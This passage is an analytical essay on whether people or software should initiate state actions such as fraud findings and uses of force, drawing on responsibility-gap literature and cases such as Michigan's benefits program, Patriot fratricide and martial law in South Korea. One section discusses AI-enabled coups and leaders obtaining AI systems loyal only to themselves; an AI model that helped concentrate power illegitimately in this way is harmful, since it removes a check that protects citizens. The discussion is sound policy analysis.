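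Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, rejects premise 1. A careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck still owes the parents an answer, because he caused a harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. If an autonomous lorry kills someone, engineers, testers, compliance officers and users may all owe an answer, so Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap that others see. This seems right, but Kiener allows the answer to be as short as "I did my best, but I failed", which would not satisfy a claimant who wants to know why a computer accused her.

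Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, rejects premise 2. A ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happens while she is asleep, because it was her job to build a crew that could sail safely without her. Likewise, a commander who uses a weapon that nobody properly understands is responsible for that choice. On this view, any gap in responsibility comes from an institution's decisions, not from the technology. Filler's reply works well when the danger was foreseeable, but less well for a rare error by a system that had passed every reasonable test.

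In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) traces responsibility to the person who switches the machine on, much as in the regress argument. In his example, someone starts an automated car factory, and the robots find a part missing and redesign the car without it. Calderonio says the robots cannot be responsible because they only executed their program. But he admits that blaming only the person who pressed the button may be too much, which leaves some of the responsibility gap open.

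Premise 4 has critics too. Matthias himself notes that society often blames nobody for an accident and shares the cost through taxes and insurance. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that responsibility gaps are sometimes welcome because they can spare people the burden of choices that have no good answer. Peter Königs thinks the gaps exist but need not be a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap nobody minds makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one.

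Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility, meaning people's sense that preventing harm is their job. A society might accept having nobody to blame for a delayed lift, but it is much harder to accept that a benefits agency cannot explain to the public why it took someone's wages.

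### Rulers need willing people

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers and police to the National Assembly. Lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances, and the assembly voted to demand an end to martial law within two and a half hours of the declaration, according to Just Security. I-CONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience* partly credits the soldiers and police officers, most of whom carried out the illegal orders half-heartedly while some actively resisted.

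Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, uses the case to support an argument along these lines:

1. A government needs many people's cooperation to use force on a large scale.
2. Some of those people will refuse or stall when the orders are plainly unlawful.
3. Machines would not.
4. So a government that leaves such actions to machines escapes a check on its power.

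*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that governments have to avoid antagonising their own security forces, or badly harming the part of the population those forces come from. Otherwise the forces might overthrow the government or stand aside while others did.

A ruler may need only a small number of people, though. The South Korean police sent about 300 officers to the assembly's entrances, and a president could pick 300 loyal ones. Officers also can't be counted on to refuse. Star Tribune's *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement* reports that the court found the national police chief carried out Yoon's orders although he clearly knew they were unlawful. In Xinjiang, officers sent most of the people their software flagged to camps.

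Premise 3 is also open to doubt, because a machine might refuse an order. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the California Law Review, quotes *Claude's constitution*, the document Anthropic wrote to shape its Claude models. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters", and tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But it applies to general-access models, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* predicts public pressure for military and government AI to follow the law, but warns that leaders may still obtain systems loyal only to themselves. Copies of one model will also probably all refuse or all comply, whereas human soldiers each decide whether to obey.

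### One fault in every case

An officer with a mistaken idea about claimants makes the mistake in his own cases, but a program with the same idea makes it in everybody's. The argument from repeated error is:

1. Software applies the same rule to every case, so it repeats any fault in the rule.
2. People make different mistakes from one another.
3. A wave of identical errors does more damage than the same number of scattered ones.
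4. Therefore people should start cases, even if they are wrong just as often.

Suppose a unit opens 10,000 cases, each with a 5% chance of being a mistake. On average it makes 500 mistakes, whoever starts the cases. If the mistakes are independent, the total will nearly always fall between 430 and 570. But if a single model starts every case, and has a 5% chance of containing a fault that spoils them all, the total will usually be zero and occasionally 10,000. Most real systems lie somewhere between these extremes. The standard deviation of the total, a measure of how far it typically strays from the average, is

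√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

where n is the number of cases, p is the chance of a mistake in each, and ρ is the correlation between the mistakes in any two cases. Here it is about 22 if ρ is 0, but about 219 if ρ is only 0.01. Even a slight tendency for cases to go wrong together makes a disastrous year much more likely.

ARI gives the military example of Project Maven, whose image recognition was first trained on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until its developers added images of Ukraine. ARI also warns that an enemy could tamper with the training data so that a system consistently mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. Corrupting a thousand analysts in the same way would be harder.

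Premise 2 is the weak point. Officers share manuals, training and prejudices, and those ordered to accept Robodebt's averages would all have made the same error. Premise 1 can also count in software's favour, because correcting a rule once corrects it for every later case. As for premise 3, many identical errors ought to be easier to notice than scattered ones, but Michigan's program ran for nearly two years before the agency stopped its automatic findings.

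### Speed as an argument for both sides

The risk of escalation supports a human first move in war:

1. Two sides' automated systems can respond to each other faster than people can follow.
2. Each may mistake the other's response for an attack.
3. So an accident can become a battle before anyone intervenes.
4. Therefore a person should begin any use of force.

A similar premise supports the opposite conclusion:

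1. Some attacks do their damage before a person can respond.
2. An automatic defence could stop them in time.
3. It would prevent more harm than its own mistakes caused.
4. Therefore a defence should not wait for a person.

An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, makes the second argument mainly about computer networks. It cites an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that exploits it. That average fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026, and the tracker projects that it will fall below a minute by 2028. If someone has to review a repair before the defender can apply it, the attacker may exploit the flaw first. In 2007, Sparrow foresaw the same pressure on weapons, and added that an enemy can jam the radio link through which a person supervises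 a machine.

These figures support premise 1 less than they appear to, because they measure the time until anyone exploits a flaw, and most defenders have longer than that. Premise 2 is doubtful against a clever enemy, who can study an automatic defence and learn to trigger it. Premise 3 depends on what the defence does, since repairing one's own software is much safer than attacking somebody else's.

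The escalation argument also has weak points. Engineers could slow a system's responses or program it to treat an ambiguous signal as harmless, but they will be reluctant to do so if they expect the other side to shoot first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country should therefore insist that its *adversaries* keep people in control. A rival's runaway machine is dangerous to both sides, but it is difficult to check that the rival has complied.

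The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first mostly concerns machines that fire at people or ships that may not be attacking, while the second mainly supports automatic interception.

### What people miss

Human first moves have faults of their own, which suggests this argument for software:

1. People start cases inconsistently, single out some groups unfairly, and overlook serious wrongdoing.
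2. Software can find the cases they miss and apply one standard to everyone.
3. The state should treat like cases alike.
4. Therefore software should start the cases.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. Neighbours report people out of spite, and OpenAI's software flagged the future Tumbler Ridge attacker months before the attack, but staff decided not to call the police. Premise 2 is more doubtful. Software often learns from records of investigations that biased humans started, and Filler warns against mistaking consistency for morality. An algorithm trained in cities may consistently flag ordinary rural behaviour as hostile. Premise 3 is sound, but finding every offender has a drawback. Forethought points out that the friction of a large bureaucracy has always limited what governments can do to people. A law that seems tolerable when officials enforce it occasionally may be oppressive when software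 detects every breach.

A second argument is that even when software starts a case, an innocent person is protected if somebody competent examines the evidence before anything happens to her. A reviewer who can stop a case at the end of the process has more evidence than an officer at the beginning, so human judgment is worth more at the end. European passenger screening supports this, since human reviewers cleared at least five out of six people whom the automated checks had flagged.

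But the first premise leaves out the harm an investigation can do before anyone reaches a verdict, such as secret surveillance or a frightening letter. The second fails if all the later evidence comes from the same software. The comparison is also unfair because it matches people who review cases well against people who start them badly. It should include tired reviewers, and detectives who check a tip before acting on it.

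Finally, refusing to rely on AI can do harm. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring one to confirm each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose. Filler makes a comparable argument about war. Commanders are answerable for civilian deaths they could have avoided, and a tightly constrained AI system might sometimes cause fewer deaths than a slower or less discriminating human process. A commander who rejects such a system merely to avoid blame therefore does wrong.

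One can accept that commanders should avoid needless deaths and still believe that killing someone by mistake is worse than failing to save someone. A bigger problem is that commanders cannot know which option would kill fewer people without evidence that the AI systems can be trusted. The Cipher Brief's contributor, who broadly favours faster automation, concedes that this evidence does not yet exist for most of them.

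### Starting and stopping

The argument from answerability concerns who can stop an action. Sparrow accepts that human approval of every lethal decision would avoid the problem of responsibility he raises, at least for now. But he says the problem returns if a pilot relies on an AI system to tell friend from foe, so the approver needs independent evidence. An officer with such evidence can answer for a case even if software proposed it.

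The escalation argument also requires only a person who can refuse before the first shot. The defensive argument opposes requiring a person to start or approve the machine's action, but it allows a person to stop the machine afterwards. The argument about repeated error requires someone who can stop the whole system, because a reviewer who sees one case at a time may never notice the pattern. Cases that people start help a little, because the model did not choose them.

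The argument about needing willing people depends most clearly on who makes the first move. A veto lets the person reviewing the AI's choices refuse, but having humans start each case requires the cooperation of many more people. At the reported pace, one officer could have approved all 37,000 of Lavender's names in about 26 working days. If building each case from scratch took an analyst one day, the same list would keep about 150 analysts busy for a year, and any of them might object or talk to a journalist.

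The argument about what people miss also concerns starting cases, because a veto cannot open a case that no one has opened. Inaction can cause harm when nobody starts a case or when approval comes too late.

### Limits set in advance

One compromise lets machines start actions within limits people set on their place, time, number and type. Filler regards this as real control because a commander who authorises attacks on certain kinds of target within set bounds delegates only the execution. Forethought suggests similar rules for autonomous weapons, such as confining them to a geographical area and capping the force any one person can command.

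In Michigan, a limit on the number of findings would have helped most. Suppose the agency had paused its program after 100 fraud findings until staff had reopened 20 of them. If the early findings were as bad as the later ones, about 19 of the 20 would have been wrong. A limit on the type of finding might have achieved nothing, because wages that the program had wrongly spread over several weeks looked just like the concealed wages it was supposed to find.

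The Patriot battery that shot down an American F/A-18 in 2003 is a harder case for limits on automatic firing. According to ARI, the army had already responded to the loss of the British Tornado by keeping launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. An officer's order to make the launchers ready then accidentally removed that safeguard. A cap on the number of launches would not have saved the pilot either, since the first engagement killed him. Shorter periods in automatic mode might have helped, but would have left the troops below less protected.

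### Reversible actions only

Another rule, like the one suggested for automated cyber defence, would let machines start only actions that people can undo. The Cipher Brief's contributor wants policy to distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones, and contained effects from uncontained ones, instead of requiring a human in the loop for everything.

The Michigan case shows why "reversible" needs a careful definition. The state could in principle return the money it took, but a refund years later does not restore a home someone lost in the meantime. A workable definition is that an action is reversible if the agency can restore the person's position before lasting harm occurs, and must do so at its own expense. Under this rule, the program could have sent claimants questions about a discrepancy, but a person would have had to make any finding of fraud. The rule also needs to limit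 the number of actions, because a thousand letters that each look harmless can overwhelm the staff who are supposed to correct mistakes.

For the Patriot, the rule would allow the software to track an object, sound an alarm and turn a launcher, but not to fire. That would have prevented the automatic launch in April 2003, but it would also have prevented automatic fire at real missiles, which is the purpose of the automatic mode. An exception for incoming missiles, which have no crew, would restore that defense, but it would also have covered both of the 2003 errors, because in each case the software reported a missile that was not there.

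### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a standard of meaningful human control that does not require a person to start or approve each action. The standard has two conditions. *Tracking* means the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of its designers and users, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. *Tracing* means at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and recognises their moral responsibility for it.

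Michigan's program fails the tracking condition because the state had reason to penalise people who lied, but the program responded to unanswered questionnaires and to discrepancies it had created. It probably fails the tracing condition too, because nobody was checking its conclusions. The Patriot battery also failed to track its users' reasons when it fired at a missile that did not exist. The officer who gave the order does not satisfy the tracing condition, because he did not understand what the order would do. Somebody further up, such as an engineer or a commander who knew how standby worked, might satisfy it.

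The standard explains well what went wrong in both cases. It is less useful beforehand, because it does not specify how reliably a system must track reasons. The same kind of battery engaged nine real missiles in that campaign, so someone could argue that it tracked its users' reasons well on the whole.

The test also depends on whose reasons count. The platform in Xinjiang responded closely to what the authorities wanted, and its effects were easy to trace to officials who knew what it did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the reasons must be *moral* ones, which the authorities did not have. But then anyone applying the test must first decide whether the people in charge are acting rightly, and a government that is acting wrongly will seldom agree that it has failed the test.
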